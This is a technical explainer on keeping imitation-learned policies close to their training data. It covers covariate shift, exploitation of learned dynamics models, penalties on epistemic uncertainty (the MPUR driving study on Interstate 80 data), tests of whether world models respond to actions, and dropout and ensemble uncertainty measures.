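# Penalising Model Uncertainty over Multi-Step Rollouts to Keep an Imitation Policy Near Its Training Data

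## Why a policy learned from recordings drifts away from them

Imitation learning uses recordings of someone doing a task to train a policy, a function that chooses an action from the current state, to control a car, a robot or a program. When the policy acts on its own, it makes small errors that carry it into situations the recordings never covered, and nothing in its training constrains what it does there. One safeguard is to train the policy inside a learned model of the environment and penalise it wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, summing the penalty over several future steps.

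Motorway driving makes a good running example, because Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) applied the safeguard to it in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They used 45 minutes of video from cameras above a stretch of Interstate 80 in the United States, and tracked every vehicle to get 5,596 car trajectories and about two million transitions from one moment to the next. A car's state is a small image of the lanes and neighbouring cars, together with the car's own position and velocity. An action is a pair of numbers, one for accelerating or braking and one for the change in steering angle. A demonstration is one driver's recorded sequence of states and actions.

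A dynamics model is trained to predict the next state from past states and an action. Many researchers call it a world model, though *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines that term more broadly as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced by running the dynamics model on its own predictions. It starts from a recorded state, where the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next state. The policy then chooses its next action from that predicted state, and the process repeats.

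### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to learn a policy from such recordings, and it does not use the dynamics model. For each recorded state, it compares the policy's action with the driver's and adjusts the policy until the two match. It treats every state-action pair as a separate example, as an image classifier treats a photograph and its label.

Supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. That assumption fails for a policy because its actions determine which states come next. Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far left. A second later, the car is closer to the lane marking than almost any recorded driver was. The policy has little training data for that position, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the car moves further out. Competent drivers rarely get into such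 positions, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. The difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it meets when it acts is called covariate shift. Henaff and colleagues credit Pomerleau with first noticing it in his 1991 work on neural-network driving.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the damage can get. Let ε be the rate at which the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let the policy act for N steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give, the result is

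$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + N^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the expected extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further consequences. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10.

The extra factor of a hundred comes from mistakes the policy never recovers from. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps can mean a one-in-ten chance of a wrong first action and no errors afterwards. If that first error ruins the whole drive, all 100 steps cost 1 each, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem whose cost follows this arithmetic, so no tighter bound holds in general. Ross and colleagues cite a milder case in which a sequence predictor takes its own previous output as input. At the same error rate and length, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes,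 which is 47 times the linear figure.

This bound describes the worst case. Total cost cannot exceed N, so at 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the bound is uninformative because it equals the maximum of 1,000. Growth stays linear if a single wrong action does only limited damage before an expert could recover from it, and if the policy's error rate is low on the states it visits itself. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm addresses the second condition. It runs the policy, has an expert label each state reached with the right action, adds these labelled states to the training data and retrains. Traffic-camera footage provides no expert to label the new states.

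Theoretical results for continuous actions, such as steering and braking, have since become more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step multiplied the error by 1.05, 100 steps would multiply it by about 130. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result covers any algorithm that learns only from expert data and returns a smooth policy with at most simple noise. That description seems to fit a policy trained in a dynamics model, if the model is also learned only from the expert's recordings, so this safeguard comes with no general guarantee against exponential error growth.

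The theorem has useful exceptions, though. Error need not compound if the policy has a more complex form, or if the expert data already spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) used both exceptions to derive guarantees for common practices. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between, which is enough to prevent compounding error when the system is stable without feedback. In noise injection, someone perturbs the expert's actions during data collection so that the recordings include recoveries. Noise injection requires control over data collection, and nobody could perturb the actions of the drivers recorded on Interstate 80. Chunking doesn't require that control,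 so it is probably worth trying before building a dynamics model if the system is naturally stable.

### Why training in a learned model does not help by itself

A dynamics model seems to make it possible to correct drift when no expert is available. The policy can drift during a simulated rollout, and training can use the later consequences to correct the action that caused the drift, without putting a real car at risk.

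But the dynamics model is trained on the same recordings as the cloned policy, so it has the same gaps. Henaff and colleagues illustrate this with several curves fitted to one set of points. Outside the region the points cover, the shape of each curve is determined by its functional form rather than by data. Similarly, a dynamics model with no data on cars at forty degrees to the lane will still return a prediction for one, but the prediction is arbitrary.

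Training moves the policy towards whatever lowers the predicted cost, so the model's arbitrary errors do more harm than they would if the policy ran into them at random. When the model wrongly predicts a crash, the policy learns to avoid that situation and little is lost, but when it wrongly predicts an easy drive, training moves the policy towards the error. For example, if the predicted image of a badly angled car happens to omit the neighbouring vehicles, the model predicts no cost for coming too close to them, and swerving becomes the best strategy in the model.

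A policy can do well in the dynamics model by using the model's errors, then do badly in reality, which researchers call model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured an extreme case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They recorded random play in a game based on Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained a policy entirely inside it. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. At the setting with the least randomness in the model's predictions, the policy survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where a random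 policy survives 210. In some early rollouts, the policy moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements by the policy made it disappear.

Their remedy was to make the model's predictions noisier. At a suitable noise level, the score fell to 918 in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. More noise lowered the real score to 753. The noise setting applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar states, which is one reason to look for a correction that acts only where data are missing.

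The same failure occurs in different systems. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows a maze route that reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven because the model lets it pass through a wall. In a text game from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the policy tried the command "dance". The world model generated a reply that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points, and the policy then tried "sing". These examples don't show how often such failures happen.

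A model's prediction errors sometimes stay small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences. It suggests that errors have little room to accumulate because the prediction horizon is short and the method makes a new plan at every step. One task with an accurate model is limited evidence, but it shows that the size of the problem depends on how a builder uses the model.

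How much a policy exploits errors in its model depends on whether new data keep arriving. When the policy acts in the real environment between rounds of training, these errors tend to get corrected: the policy goes where the model is too optimistic, the real outcome enters the dataset, and refitting the model removes the error. With a fixed dataset, the error stays, and further training gives the policy more opportunity to find it. Learning from fixed data can still succeed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites Dreamer 4, which learned long sequences of Minecraft behaviour from offline data, but adds that imagined trajectories remain limited by the model's accuracy and the data's coverage.

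### Two kinds of uncertainty

The builder therefore needs a signal that identifies which predictions are supported by training data. The model's own uncertainty is the natural candidate, provided it is the kind that comes from a lack of data.

More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or noise in the observations. Aleatoric uncertainty is high in dense traffic. Even after training on two million transitions, the model cannot predict whether the driver ahead will brake.

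Henaff and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity for covariance, following an approach by Depeweg and colleagues (2018). Let θ range over versions of the dynamics model that are all plausible given the data. Let z be the latent variable, an extra random input that stands for whatever the past and the action do not determine. The spread of the predicted next state ŝ then splits into two parts:

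$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{s}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}_{z}[\hat{s}]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{z}(\hat{s})\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is how much the average predicted outcome varies between versions of the model. The aleatoric part is the spread of predicted outcomes within a single version, averaged over versions.

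Two invented examples show how the epistemic and aleatoric parts can differ. In the first, the car ahead either holds its speed or slows by 2 metres per second, with equal chances, in a situation that the recordings cover well. Two versions of the model both predict an average change of −1 with a variance of 1. Their predictions are the same, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 1. In the second, the policy's own car is at a steep angle to its lane, a situation that no recording covers. One version predicts a gap of 4 metres to the next car and the other predicts 10 metres, each with a variance of 0.1. The epistemic part is then 9 and the aleatoric part is 0.1.

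A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty would get both situations wrong. It would push the policy away from ordinary traffic, where recordings are plentiful and other drivers are merely unpredictable, and it would barely discourage the steep angle. Penalising the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would discourage the steep angle but would still penalise the policy for driving near other people. Only epistemic uncertainty reflects missing data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes it as the usual target of uncertainty penalties in learning from fixed datasets.

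### The safeguard and its ancestry

The safeguard fits a dynamics model to the recordings, holds it fixed, and rolls the policy forward inside it for several steps. At every predicted step, it adds an uncertainty cost, which grows with the model's epistemic uncertainty, to the policy cost, which measures how badly the policy does the task. It then trains the policy to lower the sum over the whole rollout. This penalises an action that leads out of the data a few steps later, even when the next state still resembles the recordings.

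Training a controller through a learned model goes back at least to Nguyen and Widrow's "truck backer-upper" of 1989, which steered a trailer truck. In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), they first train one neural network to emulate the system, then train a second to control the emulator, and finally use the second to control the real system. Learning continues while the system runs, so the emulator's mistakes can be corrected. The method does not penalise the emulator's uncertainty.

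*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) showed how a planner can fail when it ignores model uncertainty. The simulated task was to move a cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. A planner that treated a model built from 50 data points as correct succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the path it chose ran far from the data. Schneider's cautious planner used the same 50 points but replaced each single predicted outcome with a probability distribution that accounted for how little data lay nearby. It minimised expected cost, including a penalty of a million for a dropped pole. It had no separate cost for uncertainty, so its caution came from averaging over possible outcomes. From 17 units away it succeeded at a cost of 12,393, and two further rounds of data collection and planning reduced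 the cost to 6,270.

Henaff and colleagues name two earlier methods that are closer to their own. Englert and colleagues (2013) imitated whole trajectories instead of single actions. They used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error estimate with each prediction, on problems with few dimensions. Depeweg and colleagues, besides splitting the uncertainty, proposed an uncertainty penalty for training policies, also on problems with few dimensions.

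The 2019 driving study applied both ideas to predicted images of traffic. Its main method, MPUR (model-predictive policy with uncertainty regularisation), combines a policy cost with an uncertainty cost. In tests on recorded traffic, the car reached the end of the road about three times in four with MPUR, but never did after the same training without the uncertainty cost. A companion method, MPER (E for "expert"), replaces both costs with the distance between the predicted trajectory and the recorded one. MPER therefore needs recordings of good drivers, while MPUR can learn from any recordings that cover the states a good driver would visit.

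## Training a dynamics model that responds to actions

The safeguard works only if the dynamics model's predictions change when the action changes. MPUR trains the policy by gradient descent: it computes how a small change in the policy's parameters ψ would change each cost. That effect has to pass through the model's predicted state ŝ:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial\psi}=\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial\hat s}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat s}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial\psi}$$

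The middle factor is the model's sensitivity to the action a. When it is close to zero, the whole product is too, so the policy receives almost no gradient from either the policy cost or the uncertainty cost.

A model that is insensitive to actions also makes unfamiliar actions look safe. If every plausible version of the model predicts that the car stays in its lane however hard the policy steers, epistemic uncertainty is low because the versions agree. A swerve that no recorded driver made then receives almost no penalty. A builder should therefore check that the model responds to actions before choosing an uncertainty measure.

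Good accuracy on held-out recordings doesn't rule the fault out, because a driver's action is often predictable from the situation. Drivers who close in on a slow car brake. A model can learn that a small gap precedes a lower speed, make no use of the action, and still be right about nearly every recorded case. Given a small gap and hard acceleration, it would still predict that the car slows down. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write this down formally. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of the next state, and π(a | s) the probability that the recorded driver chooses action a in state s. The recordings then contain transitions distributed as

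$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da,$$

which no longer depends on the action. Where drivers nearly always do the same thing, a model that learns only this average has almost the same training error as one that learns T itself.

### The recordings

The Interstate 80 recordings come from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme, which filmed six lanes and an on-ramp from a 30-storey building in the San Francisco Bay Area. They total 45 minutes, in three 15-minute segments from different times of day, and cover the change from free-flowing traffic to congestion. Henaff and colleagues used 80% of the car trajectories for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Because they split the data by trajectory, a test car may appear as a neighbour in a training image.

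Tracking yields only coordinates and vehicle sizes, so the researchers drew an image of 117 by 24 pixels for each car at each time step, centred on that car. The red channel shows the lane markings, the green channel shows the neighbouring vehicles as rectangles, and the blue channel shows the car itself. Four more numbers give the car's position and velocity. A list of neighbours' coordinates would be more compact, but its length would change as cars come and go, its order would be arbitrary, and the lanes would need a separate mathematical description.

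The data include no pedal or steering-wheel recordings, so the actions also come from the trajectories. If Δp_t is the car's displacement from step t to step t+1, the acceleration is |Δp_{t+1}| − |Δp_t|, and the steering component is the part of Δp_{t+1} − Δp_t perpendicular to the direction of travel. The car's velocity and action therefore determine its own next movement, which a builder could compute with exact kinematics instead of learning.

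*pytorch-PPUU*, the study's published code, includes the rendering pipeline and a trained dynamics model to download. Its scripts train the dynamics model first, then load it in a separate stage to train the policy.

### The stochastic model step by step

The dynamics model receives the last 20 states and an action, and predicts the next state. During training, one prediction goes like this:

1. A state encoder turns the 20 images and the 20 position-and-velocity vectors into one long vector. Convolutional layers process the images and fully connected layers the numbers.
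2. An action encoder turns the two numbers of the action into a vector of the same length.
3. A posterior network receives the same 20 states and also the true next state. It outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution, and a random draw from that distribution is the latent variable z. A further layer expands z to the common length.
4. The model adds the three vectors together, and a decoder turns the sum into the next image and the next position and velocity.

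The posterior network can't be used for real prediction, because it needs the answer as input. When the model later runs on its own predictions, z comes from the prior, a fixed Gaussian that is the same in every situation. The training loss has one term for accuracy and one that keeps the posterior close to the prior:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert s_{t+1}-f(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s_{1:t},s_{t+1})\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

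Here f is the dynamics model, q the posterior and p the prior. The squared error sums the squared differences between the predicted and the true state over all pixels and numbers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior lies from the prior, and is zero only when they are identical. For one latent dimension and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but a draw from that posterior carries no information about the next state. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 instead, the draw gives the decoder quite precise information and the divergence rises to about 3.8.

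The weight β thus sets how strongly training penalises passing information about the future through z. If β is too low, the posterior encodes the next state in detail, and the decoder predicts poorly when z is sampled from the prior, because it was rarely trained on similar values. If β is too high, z carries no information and the model is effectively deterministic.

A deterministic model has no z, so it predicts a single outcome even when several are possible. Expected squared error is lowest when that prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If the car ahead is equally likely to stay in its lane or move left, the image that minimises this error shows a half-bright car in both lanes. The next prediction starts from that image, so the blur builds up. In the 200-step rollouts that Henaff and colleagues show, the deterministic model's images get steadily blurrier, while the stochastic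 model's images stay sharp and different draws of z produce different traffic.

They trained the model for 200,000 updates without the latent variable, kept a copy as the deterministic baseline, then added the latent variable and trained for another 200,000 updates. Each update ran the model for 20 steps. They applied dropout to every layer because their uncertainty measure depends on it.

The stochastic model's sharper predictions helped the policy only slightly. In the paper's main comparison, MPUR policies trained with the deterministic model drove 69.1% of test cars to the end of the road, compared with 71.8% for those trained with the ordinary stochastic model.

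### How the latent variable absorbs the action

The latent variable can also make the model insensitive to actions. The posterior network receives the true next state, which already contains the effect of the driver's action. If the driver brakes and the car loses 1 metre per second, the posterior can encode that drop in z, and the decoder can predict it correctly from z even if the action encoder contributes nothing. During policy training, z comes from the prior and is independent of the policy's action, so the predicted car speeds up and slows down at random, whatever the policy does.

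In principle the KL term discourages this, since it penalises information that arrives through z but not through the action, but in practice the penalty was too weak. Henaff and colleagues found that the model with the ordinary posterior responded less to actions, especially when they inferred z from the recorded future instead of drawing it from the prior.

Their remedy, z-dropout, sometimes cuts the route through z during training. With probability p_u, the model draws z from the prior instead of the posterior:

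$$u\sim\text{Bernoulli}(p_u),\qquad z_t\sim(1-u)\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)+u\,p(z)$$

When u = 1, z carries no information about the next state, so the model can predict the effect of braking only from the action. The rest of the time, it can still use the posterior for what the action doesn't determine, such as a neighbouring vehicle's lane change.

An ablation in the paper's appendix varies both the training method and the source of the latent variables during policy training. These runs are separate from the main comparison.

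| Dynamics model | Latents drawn from the prior | Latents inferred from the recorded future |
|---|---|---|
| With z-dropout | 72.1% success, 168.2 m | 30.8% success, 126.1 m |
| Without z-dropout | 63.6% success, 157.4 m | 19.2% success, 86.0 m |

Success means reaching the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road, and the distances are averages. The benefit of z-dropout is 8.5 percentage points in the left-hand column, but the appendix gives no spread over repeated runs. The main comparison does give a spread, and the gap there is only 3 points (74.8 ± 3.0 against 71.8 ± 1.0), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

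The source of the latents matters far more. Inferring them from the recorded future lowers performance by more than 40 points with either model. Henaff and colleagues suggest that latents inferred from one real trajectory are consistent with each other and can together account for everything the actions would have explained, whereas latents drawn independently at each step partly cancel each other's spurious effects. Drawing latents from the prior is therefore the better choice when training the policy, with or without z-dropout.

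MPER, the companion method that imitates whole trajectories, fits the same explanation. It has to infer its latents from the recorded future because it compares its predictions with that future. It succeeded in 63.7% of tests with the deterministic model and 4.6% with the stochastic one. The latents could probably reproduce much of the recorded trajectory whatever the policy did, which kept the distance to that trajectory small and left little error for training to correct.

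### Testing whether predictions depend on the action

The basic test is to run the model twice from the same history, changing only the action, and compare the predictions. With a stochastic model, both rollouts need the same draws of z, or random differences will look like a response to the action. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this test counterfactual divergence testing and suggests reporting the share of action changes that produce a detectable change in outcome. It adds that most benchmarks measure the quality of a model's output and don't explicitly test whether predictions change appropriately with actions.

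Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *ActSWM* that prediction accuracy can be badly misleading. They tested LeWorldModel, a small model that predicts a compressed encoding of the next video frame, on recordings of people playing Minecraft. From each starting point they ran the model for 32 steps with the player's recorded actions and for 32 steps with every action set to zero. They then measured how similar each predicted state was to the state that really followed, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. With the recorded actions, a version that received three past frames scored 0.239, and a version that received 32 past frames and was trained on multi-step rollouts scored 0.972. The second version scored 0.970 with all actions set to zero, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it responds to actions.

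The longer history made the model more accurate and gave it more information for guessing what the player would do next. MPUR's dynamics model also receives a long history of 20 states, so its builder can't assume that it responds to actions either.

Zeroing the actions is a convenient contrast but suits some tasks badly. On a motorway, a zero action means holding speed and direction, which most drivers do most of the time, so zeroing the actions would change even a perfect model's predictions only slightly. Hard braking and a clear steering movement would make better contrasts there.

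An average over all states can also hide failures in some of them. Nam and colleagues measure sensitivity separately for each state by replacing the recorded action with others from a fixed set, while keeping the state the same, and averaging the change in the model's internal representation. In four simulated tasks, sensitivity was lower where the goal tightly constrained the recorded behaviour. In one task, an agent pushes a block, and when it is far from the block, the recordings mostly show it moving towards the block. The equivalent for driving would be to report sensitivity separately for cars close behind another vehicle, where nearly every driver brakes and a wrong prediction is most dangerous. Low sensitivity suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because in some states the action makes little difference.

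All these tests detect a response without checking that it is the right one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compare it with the truth. They perturb one action, record the true change Δ in the following states and the predicted change Δ̂, and compute

$$AP=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

A perfect model scores 0. A model whose predictions don't depend on the action has Δ̂ = 0 and scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than no response. Because the measure uses differences, an error common to both predictions cancels out.

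For this check, the tester must return the environment to exactly the same state and try another action, which in practice requires a simulator. The traffic recorded on Interstate 80 cannot be rerun with a different action. The tester can still check the predicted change in the car's own velocity there, because the correct change follows from the definition of the action. How the other drivers would have reacted remains unknown.

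Gaggar and colleagues also used the measure to compare training data. They retrained the dynamics part of one model on 100,000 interactions of three kinds: successful demonstrations, demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and a uniform sweep of the robot's workspace. Plain and noisy demonstrations gave similar errors in the predicted state, but the noisy ones made the predicted response to actions more accurate, by about 16% in a pushing task and 48% in a peg-insertion task. The sweep did worst on both measures, probably because it spread the data too thinly. Noise injection, which reduces compounding error in behaviour cloning, also seems to help the dynamics model, though the evidence covers only two simulated tasks.

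### How recent robot models take in actions

Many robot world models of the last two years have no latent variable that could encode information about the action. They predict a single encoding of the next camera image, and a planner compares the predicted results of many candidate action sequences. The predictions must depend on the actions for planning as much as for computing a useful gradient, since the planner can't rank candidates that all lead to the same prediction. These models can still learn to predict the next image from the history while ignoring the action.

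*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an existing image encoder that it keeps frozen, to turn an image into one vector per patch. A small network converts the action into another vector, and the model attaches a copy of it to every patch vector. The model then predicts the next image's patch vectors and is trained with a squared-error loss. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one) between two frames. A transformer receives each action as a separate token, in sequence with the gripper's state and the image features. The model was trained on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps this approach but trains on a much larger mixture of demonstrations from different robots.

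Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared ways of feeding actions into the model by planning success. They recommend adaptive layer normalisation, in which the action rescales and shifts the activity inside each layer of the network. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will be sensitive to actions. LeWorldModel uses this method, and its score moved from 0.972 to 0.970 in the Minecraft test.

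There are few direct measurements of how DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC respond to actions. Terver and colleagues ran both, along with their own model, from one starting image of a robot arm at a cup, with commands to move up while either opening or closing the gripper. They present the results as pictures, without a score. *V-JEPA 2* reports a sweep over possible movements from one starting image towards one goal image. The best-scoring movement was in the right direction but about 5 centimetres long, half the true 10 centimetres, so the model's predictions do depend on the action. The robot also completed 80% of its attempts to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, which would be hard to explain if the model were insensitive to actions.

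Nam and colleagues tested models including DINO-WM on new goals in familiar environments. Prediction and planning often got worse across the models, most consistently when the new task required contact with an object. Some of this decline came from failure to handle new images, so it doesn't cleanly measure sensitivity to actions. However, models that received the true physical state instead of images showed the same losses in contact tasks.

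Robot models can also respond strongly to an action but interpret it incorrectly. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the camera image, and its developers tried several camera positions by hand before one worked well. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) expressed the same physical actions in another convention, much as one might replace target positions with offsets from the current position. Correct action selection fell from 53% to 15%. A test that only checks whether predictions differ between actions could miss this fault, so a builder should set the units, axes and reference point of the actions before training and check them again when reusing a model.

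### Remedies when the recordings are fixed

Several newer methods make sensitivity to actions part of the training loss and need no new data. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to recover the action from the difference between two consecutive encoded states, which is possible only if that difference contains information about the action. In a test that held 512 starting histories fixed and varied only the last action, LeWorldModel's average responses to the different actions overlapped near zero, while Delta-JEPA's were clearly separate. Planning success rose from 74.9% to 100% in a navigation task and from 64.1% to 79.3% in moving a cube, but only from 79.9% to 81.3% in reaching with a two-joint arm.

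The second network receives the difference between the two states for a reason similar to the one behind z-dropout. When it received both states in full, it could pick up cues about the action from the later state alone, without using the change between the two. Success in the block-pushing task was 76.5% with the full states and 89.1% with the difference.

Gan and colleagues add a penalty when rollouts with recorded actions and rollouts with zero actions are too similar, and they also require that a network can recover the action. That network keeps its random initial weights, so the encoded states have to adapt to it. In the Minecraft test, their model scored 0.923 with recorded actions and 0.163 with zero actions. This gap is weak evidence by itself because the training loss directly rewards it. The planning results are better evidence, with success rising from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts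 at mining stone and from 11 to 17 at building a pillar. When they trained the action-recovery network with the rest of the model, the gap was still large but accuracy with recorded actions fell to 0.698, so anyone who adds such a term should track both the gap and this accuracy.

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) instead optimises the dataset for how much its actions influence what follows. A builder working from traffic-camera recordings cannot add such data, but can still change the loss or use z-dropout. Neither method reveals what would have happened after an action that no recorded driver took.

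## Choosing a measure of the model's uncertainty

MPUR trains the policy by gradient descent, so its measure of epistemic uncertainty must be differentiable. It must also take little compute, because training evaluates it at every predicted step.

### Disagreement between dropout masks

Henaff and colleagues base their measure on dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden units of a neural network to zero. Builders normally use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, but MPUR leaves it on. Each choice of units to drop, called a mask, turns the trained network into a slightly different copy of itself. One predicted step then goes like this:

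1. Take the history of states, the policy's action and one draw of the latent variable z.
2. Run the model K times on these same inputs, with a different mask each time.
3. For each output, compute the variance across the K predictions.
4. Add up the variances.

$$U(\hat s_{t+1})=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_{k=1,\dots,K}\Big(f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)_j\Big)$$

Here θ_k stands for the model's weights under mask k, and j indexes the d outputs. In the driving study, the outputs are 8,424 pixel values and the four numbers for position and velocity.

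The copies tend to make similar predictions on recorded inputs because training drew a new mask at every update and pushed each copy's prediction towards the same recorded outcome. Training did not push their predictions together on inputs far from the recordings. Henaff and colleagues also rely on a 2016 result by Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a probabilistic model, with each mask acting as a random sample from the weights that are plausible given the data.

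Suppose that there are three copies and only two outputs, a position and a speed:

| Action | Predicted positions | Predicted speeds | Variances | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 0.0067 + 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| Unusual swerve | 2.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 10.0, 10.6, 9.4 | 0.667 + 0.240 | 0.91 |

The two actions have the same average prediction, position 2.0 and speed 10.0. A policy cost computed from that average would therefore be the same for both, but U is 68 times higher for the swerve.

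In the example, the copies predict positions of 2, 2 + a and 2 − a for an action of size a, where a is 0.1 for the familiar action and 1 for the swerve. Position contributes 2a²/3 to U, and the gradient of that contribution with respect to a is 4a/3. Training therefore pushes the policy towards smaller values of a, and the gradient is ten times larger at the swerve than at the familiar action.

The sum of the output variances depends on the outputs' units. Changing speeds from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies their variance by about 13, so the outputs need a common scale before their variances are summed.

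Dropout is a fairly crude approximation. Henaff and colleagues note that methods of its type can underestimate uncertainty, because they may settle on one group of plausible weights and miss others. An alternative from Depeweg and colleagues can give better estimates, but it needs several samples of the weights while the dynamics model is training. Henaff and colleagues rejected it because this would take too much memory with images.

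### What holding the latent variable fixed removes

All K copies receive the same z, which separates uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to unpredictable traffic. In the covariance identity from the first section, the aleatoric part is the spread that different draws of z produce within one copy, so it is zero when there is only one draw. The remaining variance is across copies. This is the epistemic part, except that one draw of z replaces the average over all draws.

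The approximation can overstate the epistemic part when the copies use z in opposite ways. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one copy predicts a change in speed of z while another predicts −z. Both copies predict the same distribution, with an average of 0, so the epistemic part is 0. But at z = 1 their predictions are +1 and −1, so the measured variance is 1.

Dropout copies share most of their weights, so z probably has much the same effect in all of them, but nothing ensures this for separately trained models. Anyone who replaces dropout with an ensemble should therefore average each model's predictions over many draws of z before comparing the models.

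Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, run every model in an ensemble with several draws of z. They could compute both parts from these samples, but they deliberately use the total spread, σ. When their method learns how good actions are, it weights each simulated transition by 1/(σ + 1). Noisy examples should get less weight in such an estimate wherever the noise comes from, and *WIMLE* proves that positive weights leave the correct answer unchanged. A penalty, however, changes which policy is best, so it should still leave out the aleatoric part.

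*EpicWorldModel* (2026) does the reverse of MPUR. It keeps one set of weights and measures how much predictions vary over random inputs, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The method uses this measure to send an agent towards places it cannot yet see, where looking around would resolve the uncertainty. The measure would be unsuitable as a penalty for missing training data, which causes epistemic uncertainty instead.

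### Ensembles and predicted variances

An ensemble replaces the masks with N models trained separately from different random starting weights. Let μ_i be the average outcome that model i predicts. MOReL, a 2020 method for learning from fixed data, uses the largest difference between any two models:

$$\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$$

In the three-copy example, the largest difference is 0.28 for the familiar action and 2.33 for the swerve. The ratio is about 8, compared with 68 for U. U is a variance, so it squares the differences and penalises extreme disagreement much more steeply. The largest difference also gives a less smooth gradient, because only the two most distant models contribute and the pair can change abruptly. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies this measure to predicted rewards in multiplayer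 games, and calls it a conservative indicator.

Many dynamics models also predict a variance σ_i² for each output, trained to match the size of their own errors. *MOPO* (2020) penalises the largest predicted variance in the ensemble:

$$\max_{i}\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

Σ_i contains model i's predicted variances, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Formally, this measures aleatoric uncertainty, but a deterministic simulator has no randomness, so the predicted variance mostly reflects where the model fits badly. In *MOPO*'s comparison, this measure did about as well as ensemble disagreement on a standard benchmark and better on tasks that required going beyond the data. Both did significantly better than no penalty.

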